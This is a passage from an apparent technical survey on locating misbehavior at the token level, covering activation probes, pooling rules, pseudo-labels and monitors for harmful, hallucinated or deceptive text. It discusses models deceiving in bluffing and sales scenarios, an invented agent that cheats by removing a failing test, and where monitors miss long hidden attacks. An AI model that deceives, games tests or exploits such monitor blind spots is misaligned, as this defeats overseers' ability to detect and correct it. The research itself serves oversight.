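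Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 percent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59 percent for one of 900,000. A version of the maximum probe with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts.

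The probes differ in more than pooling, because the mean probe is linear while the others first pass the activations through a small network. Kramár and colleagues also chose every threshold using short prompts, so a different threshold might remove some of the attention probe's misses. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

These figures are detection rates for whole prompts and don't measure whether a probe locates the attack. But a rolling-window probe points to a particular ten-token window, and Kramár and colleagues know where they inserted each attack, so the same data could be used to check whether the window falls inside the attack.

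McKenzie and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, and the maximum and the rolling window came close only on one set of medical dialogues. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context spread throughout it. The evidence is much more concentrated when an attack request is hidden in a million tokens of code. If the misbehavior is a single command in a long trace, the Gemini results are probably the better guide.

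### Training with one rule and scoring with another

A probe trained with one pooling rule may not work well when responses are judged with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a test of probes fitted on the last token of each text. In all six comparisons, scoring every token and keeping the maximum gave a lower AUROC than scoring the last token alone, by up to 0.10. According to the paper, this shows only that a probe fitted at one position doesn't transfer to the rest, not that training on every token would do worse.

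In the Gemini study, a probe trained with attention and then switched to maxima caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of the long harmless prompts. A probe trained with maxima flagged 7.8 percent. This matters for maps because a map also requires a score for every token. If training used only the last token or rewarded only the average score, it did not ensure that the individual scores would be meaningful.

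### A better verdict with a worse map

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured detection and localization in agent traces. A language-model judge divided each trace into chunks, each with a distinct request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk as harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues trained the same small recurrent probe once with a label for every chunk and once with a single label for each trace.

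The metric was a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10 percent, scaled so that random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Judging whole traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe trained on coarse labels was slightly better at judging traces and much worse at finding the harmful chunks. The same pattern appeared at two other learning rates.

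This experiment compares labels rather than pooling rules, but both versions used the same rule, which gave the label to every token and weighted the tokens' losses toward the highest scores. At the temperature used, the token with a score of 6 in the 100-token example would get more than 99.9 percent of the weight, so the rule is close to a maximum. It didn't produce a good map from trace labels here, even though it matches the assumption that one harmful part makes the whole harmful.

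The ranking measure doesn't show whether the map was too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. One possible cause of the error is that a recurrent probe carries information from token to token, and training on trace labels does little to make its score fall once a harmful request is over. In that case, the map would mark the harmless replies that follow, and changing the pooling rule alone might not fix it.

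To test the second prediction directly on text, one would train a probe with each rule on the same coarse labels, choose each probe's threshold on a few labeled spans, and measure precision and recall on other labeled spans. Alfano and colleagues' chunk labels would be fine-grained enough for a first attempt. The test should include long traces, where the rules differ most, and report the verdicts and the maps separately.

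## Reading the map in text

Segmentation led to two predictions, that a map would mark only the most telling tokens of a bad span and that it would also mark harmless words that often accompany the misbehavior. Since at least 2018, researchers have compared maps from networks trained on sentence labels with marks made by people, mostly on milder problems than cheating, such as grammatical errors and insults. These comparisons support the second prediction more clearly than the first. A map of text can also mark far too much, or mark words whose high scores come from something earlier in the text.

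### Word maps from sentence labels

In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) trained networks to classify whole sentences or tweets, then checked which words the networks marked. The tasks were to find expressions of uncertainty in biomedical papers, errors in English learners' essays, and negative or positive phrases in tweets.

The network gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 and classifies the sentence from the weighted average of its words' features. A word counts as marked if its weight is above 0.5. Two extra loss terms make the weights behave more like labels. One pushes the lowest weight in every sentence toward 0, since not every word should be positive. The other pushes the highest weight toward the sentence's label, following the standard multiple-instance assumption.

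Rei and Søgaard also trained a network on labels for individual words.

| | Precision, sentence labels | Recall, sentence labels | Precision, word labels | Recall, word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 77.5 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 79.4 |
| Grammatical errors | 28.0 | 29.9 | 49.2 | 27.0 |
| Negative phrases | 29.4 | 14.4 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| Positive phrases | 37.2 | 26.0 | 36.3 | 50.7 |

On the tweets, as predicted, the network trained on sentence labels had about the same precision as the one trained on word labels but found only a third as many of the negative words and half as many of the positive ones. The threshold explains at most part of this gap, because the sentence-trained network also ranked the words less accurately. On the essays, recall was about the same with either kind of label, but a far larger share of the words the sentence-trained network marked as errors were correct.

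Sentence labels came closest to matching word labels on the uncertainty task, probably because the annotators had marked keywords such as "may". Those keywords are the evidence for the sentence's label, so a network that finds the evidence has found the right words. A cheat that spans several lines of ordinary-looking code is more like the negative phrases than like these keywords.

A high weight shows that a word matters to the verdict, but not which verdict it supports. Rei and Søgaard found that the network for positive tweets gave a high weight to the word "disappointing", which is useful to that network because it suggests that the tweet isn't positive.

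### When every word scores 0.99

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, attached the same weighting method to RoBERTa, a transformer. On the uncertainty task, the combined model classified sentences slightly better than the older network, but its map was almost useless.

| | F1, sentences | F1, words |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 84.2 | 72.4 |
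| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 8.5 |
| RoBERTa, squared weights | 87.2 | 67.3 |

In one sentence where the words expressing uncertainty were "may" and "seems", every word had a weight of 0.99. RoBERTa's layers had passed information between the words, so any word's features could indicate that the sentence contained "may". Averaging over all the words therefore worked as well as averaging over the right two. The extra loss terms didn't prevent this because the final period, with a weight of 0.00, satisfied the term for the lowest weight, and any of the other words satisfied the term for the highest.

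Bujel and colleagues fixed much of this problem by squaring the weights before averaging. A word with a weight of 0.9 normally counts three times as much as one with a weight of 0.3, but after squaring it counts nine times as much. Training can then no longer spread the weight so evenly without raising the loss. They chose the exponent by comparing word-level results on a development set, so the fix used some fine labels.

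Squaring helped much less with grammatical errors. On the learners' essays, the map marked 85 percent of the wrong words, but only 21 percent of its marks were correct, giving an F1 of 33. About 15 percent of all words in these essays are wrong, so a baseline that marks every word would have a precision of 15 percent and an F1 of 26.

This is over-localization, the opposite of the prediction. The prediction relied on a token's score reflecting evidence at or near that token. In a transformer, the evidence can be anywhere in the sentence, so the loss allows a very wide map as easily as a very narrow one.

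### Insults without an insulting word

The largest test of this kind of marking was SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition to find the toxic words in online comments. According to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), the dataset had 10,000 comments and 91 teams entered. The winning system, an ensemble of transformers, reached an F1 of 70.8.

Some toxic comments have no correct map. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that 6.1 percent of the toxic comments in this dataset have no marked words, because the toxicity is implicit. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives the example "They are silver spoon parasites", which the annotators left unmarked. Such comments violate the other half of the multiple-instance assumption, that a positive bag holds at least one positive instance. If a detector pools by the maximum, training on such a comment still raises the score of some word.

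The dataset also contains no harmless comments. A detector could therefore do well on it and still mark words in most harmless text.

A more recent comparison of coarse and fine labels comes from *MUTEX* (2026), on toxic text in Urdu. One part of the coarsely trained system picks out words, and another part has to classify the sentence from those words alone. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,|R|,$$

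where $|R|$ is the number of words picked and $\lambda$ is the price of each. This system reached an F1 of 53.8, which is 6.2 points below training on marked spans.

The penalty rules out very wide maps, but it also favors narrow ones. In the sheep example, raising the score from 5 to 6 reduced the loss by only 0.004. If including one more toxic word would reduce the loss by that much and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the system does better to leave the word out.

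### The first wrong token

Locating hallucinations is closer to locating misbehavior, because a language model wrote the text and a detector can use the model's internal numbers. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied where in a hallucinated span the signal is strongest. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which annotators marked the unsupported spans.

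Snel and Oh took four models, with about 1,400 to 2,000 hallucinated spans each, and recomputed the probabilities each model had assigned to possible next tokens. They derived several measures of uncertainty from these, including entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by position in the span and compared each group with the tokens outside the spans.

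For the first token, entropy reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8 on all four models. For later tokens, every measure was only slightly above 0.5. A likely reason is that the model's uncertainty is high only at the start. If it invents a visit to Saint Petersburg, its uncertainty may be high at "Saint", but "Petersburg" then follows almost automatically.

The median span was six to eight tokens long, so a map made from entropy would miss most of a typical span. If later tokens have an AUROC of 0.52 and all scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that marks 10 percent of harmless tokens would catch about 46 percent of first tokens and 11 percent of later ones. In a span of seven tokens, it would mark about one. Lowering the threshold can recover a sheep's body, but it can't recover the rest of this span, because catching even half of the later tokens would mean marking nearly half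 of the harmless ones.

This partly matches the first prediction, since only the most telling token stands out. But Snel and Oh didn't train a detector. The human marks show where the uncertainty lies, and a detector trained on whole answers might use that uncertainty or rely on something else. With a pooling rule close to the maximum, such a detector could get most of its accuracy from first tokens, and its map would then mark little else. The signal also varied a lot between answers, so training might favor a detector that also uses other evidence.

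Activations hold more of that evidence than the output probabilities do. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on token labels from the question-answering part of RAGTruth. A simple probe on activations reached a token-level AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, and their own method reached 0.92 to 0.94.

First tokens alone can't explain those scores. The AUROC for all hallucinated tokens is the average for first and later tokens, weighted by their numbers. If one hallucinated token in seven is a first token, a probe that ranked the first tokens perfectly would still need about 0.87 on the later ones to reach 0.89 overall. (Spans in the question-answering part may differ in length, but longer ones would only raise that figure.)

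Fine labels don't guarantee a good map either. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, trained probes on marked spans of false information in long texts. The probes' token-level accuracy was as high as 96 percent, but the best F1 in the main comparison was 0.35. When few tokens are false, a probe can reach high accuracy while marking almost no tokens as false.

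### Sensitive words in harmless conversations

The other prediction, about words that accompany misbehavior, has support from probes that monitor conversations for help with biological or chemical weapons. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on exchanges between a user and a model, with one label per exchange. Existing probes often raised false alarms when a harmless exchange contained a sensitive term. One probe flagged a novelist who wanted believable names for fictional diseases.

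A test to measure the problem combined 64 sensitive biological terms with 12 harmless settings, such as crossword clues, translations and questions about word origins. After filtering, 448 clearly innocent prompts remained. Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests.

He and colleagues blame the pooling rule in part. The strongest earlier probe averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time and gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one sensitive term can decide the verdict. Their probe keeps the windows and makes two changes to training:

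- **It averages the eight highest windows.** For a harmless exchange, training has to lower all eight.
- **It penalizes uneven scores, but only in harmless exchanges.** The penalty is the variance of the window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows. If all 100 windows of a harmless exchange score −4, the penalty is zero. If a sensitive term lifts 16 of them to 2, it is about 9, before a multiplier of 0.01.

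The penalty does not apply to harmful exchanges because most of their text is harmless too, so the scores within each one should vary. Applying it to all exchanges generally made the probe worse.

With both changes, the probe caught 35.55 percent more harmful exchanges than the strong earlier probe at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A gain of that size would raise a detection rate of 50 percent to 68 percent. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4 to 98.2, because it gives little weight to such low false-positive rates.

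The table below shows how much each change contributed on the biology tests. The measure is a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent and gives more weight to the low end of that range.

| Probe | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| With the variance penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| With the top eight windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
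| With both | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the top eight windows. He et al. attribute this to requiring several pieces of evidence to agree, but their windows overlap. A new window ends at every token, so a single token that scores 32 among tokens that score 0 raises the scores of 16 consecutive windows to 2, enough to fill all eight places. A test with windows that don't overlap would show whether separate pieces of evidence matter.

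The remedy also leaves much of the problem unsolved. On the 448 innocent prompts, the new probe's AUROC was only 1.5 points higher than the earlier probe's on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen. Most of the probes still flagged prompts from players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a virus. Language models that He and colleagues fine-tuned as classifiers lost about as much accuracy on the innocent prompts as the probes did, so the pooling rule can't be the only cause.

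The equivalent of adding photos of empty track in segmentation would be adding harmless examples that contain the same terms. The earlier probe's training data already included many harmless conversations about biology, and the false alarms persisted. This is some evidence against the simple co-occurrence explanation, although there may have been too few such conversations, or they may have used different terms. Varying their number would help distinguish these explanations.

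All of these scores are for whole exchanges. He and colleagues plot token scores for some examples but don't compare them with human marks.

### Verdicts carried forward

A class activation map shows roughly where the evidence is in an image. A language model's activations at a token, often called its hidden state, depend on all the text before it, so a high score may reflect the whole text up to that point, even if the token itself shows no misbehavior.

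*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains probes on pairs of identical beginnings of true statements, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". An earlier instruction tells the model that it is honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The probes use only the activations on the statement, yet three of the five separated the two versions perfectly on held-out pairs. A map from such a probe would mark the start of a true sentence as deceptive because of an instruction that is outside the map.

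The same probes did well on a second set of identical answers, with four of the five reaching an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99. In one example, a sales assistant tells a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. Marking the answer is reasonable here, since it is a lie in one version.

When the situation was the same but the answers differed, the best probe reached only 0.71. These probes seem to detect the situation better than the answer, though this last set also differed more from their training data.

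Some monitors carry information forward by design. For example, He and colleagues' probe is meant to use the text so far to estimate, at each token, the label of the whole exchange. They also smooth the scores in their token plots, so each plotted value combines 10 percent of the current token's score with 90 percent of the previous plotted value.

This kind of smoothing shifts a map to the right. Suppose a bad span of ten tokens scores 10 at every token and the text around it scores 0. The smoothed score is 1 at the first bad token, 4.1 at the fifth and 6.5 at the tenth, then declines slowly. A threshold of 4 misses the first four bad tokens and marks four harmless ones after the span. With the unsmoothed scores, the same threshold would have marked exactly the bad span, so a developer who wants to locate bad tokens should keep the unsmoothed scores.

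A detector can also try to separate a token's own evidence from what it inherits. Furumai and colleagues run a model over the same answer twice, with and without the documents that should support it. Adding the documents should change the hidden state more at a word they support than at an invented one.

This comparison alone would produce false alarms. Once an answer has stated a fact from the documents, the words that build on it may draw on the answer itself and change little. Furumai and colleagues therefore compute

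$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j,$$

where $\Delta h_i$ is the change at token $i$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to an earlier answer token $j$. The sum estimates how much of the documents' influence the token could have received through the rest of the answer, and $c_i$ is what remains. Their classifier sees both $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$.

They measured the maps by average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds. On Qwen, average precision was 0.47 with the change alone and 0.53 with the remainder added. Smoothing that uses the tokens on both sides and favors unbroken spans raised it to 0.59. Furumai and colleagues used much stronger smoothing for the map than for judging whole answers, so the best setting for one may not suit the other.

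### Checking a map by editing the text

A developer can find out what a mark means by changing the text and running the detector again. Suppose that an agent writes two sentences, and that a map with a threshold of 3 marks only the second. The scores here are invented:

| Text | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| I removed the failing test. The suite now passes. | 1 | 5 |
| I removed the failing test. The log is attached. | 1 | 5 |
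| I repaired the faulty function. The suite now passes. | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the marked sentence does not change the score, but replacing the sentence before it removes the high score. The detector reacted to the removal of the test, but the score appears one sentence late. If the second row had fallen to 0 and the third had stayed at 5, the detector would have been reacting to the words "the suite now passes" and would probably flag honest runs that contain them.

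A fuller check has five steps.

1. **Replace or delete the marked words.** Replacing them with neutral words of about the same length is usually safer, because deletion also moves everything that follows. If the verdict on the whole response falls, the detector was relying on those words. If it doesn't, the evidence lies elsewhere or the response contains more than enough of it.

2. **Put the marked words back and replace earlier passages one at a time.** In a model that reads from left to right, an edit can't change the scores before it. If the score on the marked words falls, at least part of it came from the edited passage. In a model like RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, the developer has to try later passages too.

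3. **Swap the topic words in both directions.** Put neutral terms into the bad response, and put the sensitive terms into a harmless one. The crossword clues and translations of He and colleagues are good models for the second half. If the high scores follow the terms, the map shows the topic.

4. **Compare matched harmless text.** For an agent, this means honest runs of the same task that contain the marked words or steps. If these get the same marks, the marks say little about misbehavior.

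5. **Repeat the first step with unmarked words chosen at random.** Any edit can disturb a detector. The effect of replacing the marked words counts only if it is clearly larger than this.

Someone also has to read each edited text, because an edit can change the correct label. In the third row of the table, the agent no longer cheats, so the detector should give a lower score. Swapping topic words can also turn a dangerous request into a harmless one.

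Estimating each word's effect by editing the sentence can miss many of the relevant words. Bujel and colleagues tested LIME, which hid random sets of words 5,000 times per sentence to estimate how much each word contributed to the model's verdict. It found 52 percent of the words expressing uncertainty, with a precision of 63 percent. On one of the two sets of essays with grammatical errors, it found 1 percent of the wrong words. Hiding one wrong word probably changes the verdict little when the sentence contains another, and the model may also treat the gap as an error.

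Misbehavior in a long trace is likely to leave evidence in several places, such as the command, its output and a later comment about it. A developer should therefore replace related passages together as well as one at a time. If replacing the command alone changes nothing but replacing all three removes the misbehavior verdict, the command may still be part of the evidence.

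## Making finer training labels from coarse ones

A developer with only coarse labels can use them to make finer labels and train on those, as segmentation researchers do with pseudo-labels. The fourth prediction was that this refinement would widen maps, but could widen them too far or entrench an early mistake.

Researchers working on text have tried at least four ways to refine labels: training a detector on its own earlier scores, sampling how a response might have continued, asking stronger models to mark the bad text, and selecting features that a model already computes. Most of this work is meant for filters that stop a harmful response midway. It starts with labels that are too broad, the crudest of which cover the whole response, whereas segmentation starts with seeds that cover too little of the object.

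### Copying the response's label

The simplest way to get token labels is to copy the response's label to every token. If a harmful response has 400 tokens and the harm starts at token 101, the first 100 labels are wrong. Many of those tokens belong to ordinary openings such as "Here is an overview", which harmless responses use too.

Suppose 60 percent of the training responses with a certain kind of prompt and opening are harmful. The cross-entropy loss on the opening is lowest when the detector gives it a score of 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every response that starts this way. The score accurately forecasts the response's label, but flagging the opening is an error because nothing harmful has appeared yet. Alfano and colleagues' coarse probe, which was poor at finding harmful chunks, learned from labels copied from whole responses to their parts.

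*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assigns labels by position instead of copying them. In a harmful response, the first ten tokens are labeled "harmless" and the last ten "harmful". The tokens in between get no label, but the loss penalizes changes in the score from one token to the next, as well as falls in the risk of harm.

They report two versions of F1. Response F1 uses the score at each response's last token, while streaming F1 counts a response as flagged if any token's score crosses the threshold. On one set of responses, the position rule raised streaming F1 from 50.9 to 83.3 but response F1 only from 84.3 to 84.6. The rule reduces stray alarms, but it doesn't determine where the harm starts. If a score rises from 0 to 1 without falling, its total change is 1 whether the rise comes at token 20 or token 380, so the two penalties don't favor either position.

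### Training on the detector's own rises

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses its detector's earlier scores to decide where the labels should change. The detector is a small network that reads a language model's activations and gives a risk score at each token. It trains for five epochs (passes through the data), the first with copied labels.

From then on, the targets for a harmful response depend on its risk scores $p_t$ from the previous epoch. The method treats each rise in risk as evidence that the harm began there, and gives token $t$ a share of the onset

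$$\rho_t = \frac{\max(p_t - p_{t-1},\, 0)}{\sum_j \max(p_j - p_{j-1},\, 0)}.$$

The new target adds up the shares so far and mixes the sum with the copied label:

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t, \qquad c_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \rho_\tau.$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the first epoch, then 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Harmless responses keep a target of 0 throughout.

In this example, the response has four tokens, and we count no rise at the first. The rises are 0.5 at token 3 and 0.3 at token 4, so their shares of the total are 0.5/0.8 and 0.3/0.8.

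| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the previous epoch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of the onset | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Target with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Target with $\beta = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |

The copied labels would have been 1 for all four tokens. The new targets stop blaming the opening.

Wei and colleagues compared schedules for $\beta$ on a test set of 533 harmful and 467 harmless responses.

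| Targets for harmful responses | Response F1 | Streaming F1 | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied labels in every epoch | 92.7 | 87.7 | 137 | 10 |
| Rises only, from the second epoch | 93.5 | 93.1 | 40 | 34 |
| Gradual change | 93.7 | 93.6 | 38 | 31 |

A detector trained on copied labels raised false alarms on 29 percent of the harmless responses. Training on refined targets cut this to 8 percent but tripled the number of harmful responses the detector missed. Total errors fell by more than half. Switching to the refined targets abruptly worked almost as well as switching gradually.

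None of these figures measures whether the detector found the onset. A detector that raised no alarm until the last token of every response would have a streaming F1 equal to its response F1, and the two are nearly equal in the last row. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that streaming F1 doesn't reflect how early an alarm comes, and they had no human-marked onsets to compare with. In one of their examples, a user asks for euphemistic ridicule of someone's weight. Streaming F1 counts the alarm as a success, although it comes at token 105 of 236, after the model has already written four taunts.

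### How self-training can entrench an error

The formula for the targets could also make an error permanent. Suppose the harm starts at token 3, but token 2 is a sensitive word and the risks are 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Token 2 gets 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 of the onset. Once $\beta$ is 0, its target is also 0.875, so the next epoch trains the detector to raise token 2's score, which was already too high.

More generally, if a risk curve starts at 0, never falls and ends at 1, its rises add up to 1, so $c_t = p_t$ at every token. With $\beta = 0$, each target is then the score the detector already gave, so the harmful response does nothing to correct where the curve rises. Only other responses can, such as harmless ones that contain the same sensitive word and have a target of 0.

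A segmentation network can also learn the errors in its pseudo-masks, but those masks usually stay fixed during training, so evidence from other images can move the network's predictions away from the errors. This effect is weaker in self-training where the targets follow the detector's own output.

Small fluctuations in the risk score can also misplace the onset. If the risk alternates between 0.10 and 0.11 for the first 200 tokens, it rises about 100 times by 0.01, which adds up to 1. A real jump of 0.8 later in the response would then get less than half of the onset. Wei and colleagues penalize falls in the risk score, which should limit this problem. Their results were almost the same without the penalty. It is unknown whether either problem occurs in practice, because checking requires marked onsets.

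### Sampling how the response continues

Another way to locate the onset is to sample continuations from many points in a response, as Subhnil and colleagues did for mathematical reasoning, and count how often the result is harmful. This evidence doesn't depend on the detector's scores, so it can't reinforce the detector's mistakes.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used this method to make training labels for a streaming filter. For each token in a harmful response, several language models take the text up to and including that token and write the rest, and a guard model judges each completed response. The token passes this test if at least 85 percent of the completed responses are judged unsafe or "controversial" (harmful depending on the context). The team chose 85 percent because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

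Relying on high risk alone can place the onset too early. After a harmful request, "Sure, here is how" may precede harmful text nearly every time, even though the words themselves are harmless. A larger model therefore also checks whether the text up to the token is already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token that meets both conditions. That token and every later one get the response's label, and the earlier ones count as safe.

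The Qwen team then compared the trained filter with human labels. Annotators agree poorly about single tokens, so they marked the earliest sentence that was unsafe or controversial. In 813 responses, the filter's first alarm fell in the marked sentence about 86 percent of the time. On 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning, it caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time. These results do measure localization, but the team dropped samples on which the annotators disagreed, and those were probably the hardest.

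Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *NExT-Guard* that the same filter tends to stop responses too early. They had people mark unsafe tokens in 300 responses and found that the filter's alarms clustered nearer the start than the marked onsets did. The two results may differ because Fang and colleagues' annotators marked only explicit harmful content, whereas the Qwen team's marked the first controversial sentence, which may come earlier. The samples also differed, since Fang and colleagues chose responses in which the unsafe text was easy to locate.

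### When deception became likely

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, apply the method to the sentences of a model's reasoning. They built five settings in which a model can gain by deceiving someone, such as a bluffing card game and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. They never tell the model to deceive. The state of the game determines the label, so a play is labeled deceptive if, for example, the player claims three queens but puts down a seven.

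From the same starting state, they sampled until they had one honest and one deceptive response. They then fixed the reasoning up to sentence $k$, sampled 50 continuations, and took the share that ended in deception as the deception rate $\hat p(k)$. A sentence counts as a commitment to deceive if

$$\hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1) > 0.3.$$

With 50 samples, the standard error is at most about 0.07 for one rate and about 0.10 for the difference between two rates, so a jump of 0.3 is unlikely to be noise.

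The full dataset covers 100,000 responses from four models. Building it took 24 GPUs about six weeks and required generating 91.5 billion tokens, even though Merrill and Srivastava tested only 14 or 15 points in each response.

Depending on the model, 16 to 58 percent of deceptive responses contained such a jump, which came on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning. In the others, the deception rate may have risen gradually, or the model may have been likely to deceive from the start. For these responses, a training label that marks one sentence as the onset of deception would be arbitrary.

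Where a jump did occur, people could usually see it. Most workers predicted deception in 26 percent of 100 examples when the excerpt stopped just before the sentence with the jump, and in 79 percent when it included that sentence. In a separate test, workers looked for the earliest sentence that made the decision clear. About a third of the time, they answered that no sentence did. When they chose one, the majority agreed with the automatic label 97 percent of the time.

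The method finds the point where the outcome became likely, and other rules find other points. In the invented run from the section on labels, a rule that looks for a 0.3 jump picks step 4, when the agent decides to cheat. A threshold of 85 percent picks step 7, when the agent saves the expected outputs in a file. If the rule also requires that a judge see the harm in the text so far, the label may move to step 10, when the agent submits its program.

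### What sampling costs

A 500-token response has 500 prefixes, one ending at each token. Ten continuations per prefix add up to 5,000 continuations for one training example.

Binary search needs far fewer continuations if the risk only rises. It tests the middle prefix first. If the risk there is above the threshold, the onset is at that prefix or earlier, and otherwise it is later. Each test halves the range, so nine tests are enough for 500 prefixes ($2^9 = 512$), or 90 continuations at 10 per test.

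The risk doesn't always rise, though. In honest responses, Merrill and Srivastava often found a sentence that lowered the deception rate by more than 0.3. Suppose the rates at five prefixes are 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The rate first passes 0.5 at prefix 2, but a binary search that starts in the middle ends at prefix 5. Prefix 5 may be the better answer if the developer wants the point after which the risk stays high. Merrill and Srivastava start with a binary search, then run eight more tests on the interval with the largest rise.

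Ten continuations are also too few for some purposes. On 100 short responses, Merrill and Srivastava compared smaller samples with a reference of 100 continuations per prefix:

| Continuations per prefix | Mean error in the rate | Large jumps found within one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 74.0% |
| 25 | 0.058 | 88.2% |
| 50 | 0.033 | 94.4% |

The true errors are somewhat larger, because the smaller samples came from the same 100 continuations as the reference.

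Noise matters most when the rule takes the first prefix above a threshold. With ten continuations, an 85 percent threshold requires at least nine to be harmful. If the true risk is 80 percent, a prefix passes about 38 percent of the time. Over five such prefixes, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent, so a token-by-token scan will tend to place the onset too early. A binary search with 50 continuations per test gives better estimates and uses 450 continuations in total, less than a tenth of the full scan's 5,000.

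For an agent, each continuation also has to start from the state the run had reached, including its files and open programs. If the developer didn't save that state, sampling may be impossible.

### Asking stronger models to mark the text

Language models can also read a response and quote the bad parts. Unlike the methods so far, this gives both the beginning and the end of each span.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Min, Pang and colleagues used four models as critics to mark errors in solutions to math problems. Each critic read each solution several times, and its score for a token is the share of those readings in which it marked the token. The researchers combined the four critics' scores in a weighted average, choosing the weights with a small set of solutions that two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, had marked.

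Weighting matters because weaker critics miss many errors. Suppose the best critic marks a wrong token in every reading and the other three never do. With equal weights, the token scores 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves it unmarked. If the best critic has a weight of 0.7, the token scores 0.7, so it is marked.

The table shows token-level F1 for the combined labels on solutions with errors, using the marks from GPT-5 and o3 as the reference.

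| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Without the weakest | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| The two strongest | 70.0 | 78.8 |

With equal weights, every weaker critic lowered the quality. Learned weights prevented this, but by this measure the weaker critics still added nothing. A developer could save money by using two good critics and a small reference set.

Min and colleagues also used the coarse label to filter the training data, leaving out solutions whose final answer was wrong but in which the critics found no error. Segmentation researchers similarly delete marks for classes that the image label rules out.

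The largest detectors trained on these labels reached a token-level F1 of 64 to 69 on four math benchmarks, above three of the four critics. A detector trained only on math scored 49 and 41 on two code benchmarks, and adding code to the training data raised these scores to 74 and 70. So a detector trained to mark one kind of misbehavior probably needs new labels for another.

All of these scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, which could miss the same errors as the critics. Human raters gave the math annotations an average of 4.6 out of 5, but raters who see a proposed mark may not notice an error that no model marked. The method also works only for misbehavior that a model can recognize from the text, so it can't catch some reward hacking.

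### Using features that already exist

Fang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder instead of making token labels. This network rewrites a language model's activations at each token as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Researchers train these autoencoders without safety labels, and many of the resulting features respond to a recognizable concept.

The coarse labels serve only to choose among the features. For each response, Fang and colleagues take the highest value that a feature reaches at any token. They then compare these maxima between unsafe and safe responses:

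$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$'s maxima and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviation. They keep about 32 features with the highest $s_j$. The risk at a token is the sum of those features' values there, each multiplied by its $s_j$.

For example, if a feature's maxima average 4 in unsafe responses and 1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, its weight is 3/2 = 1.5. A feature with averages of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 has a weight of 1/4 = 0.25. A token where only the first feature is active, with a value of 4, has a risk of 6. If only the second feature is active, with the same value, the risk is 1.

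This method never trains on its own output, so it can't entrench an error the way self-training can. But it still has the problem of rails and trains. If most responses about viruses in the sample are unsafe, a feature for viruses gets a high weight.

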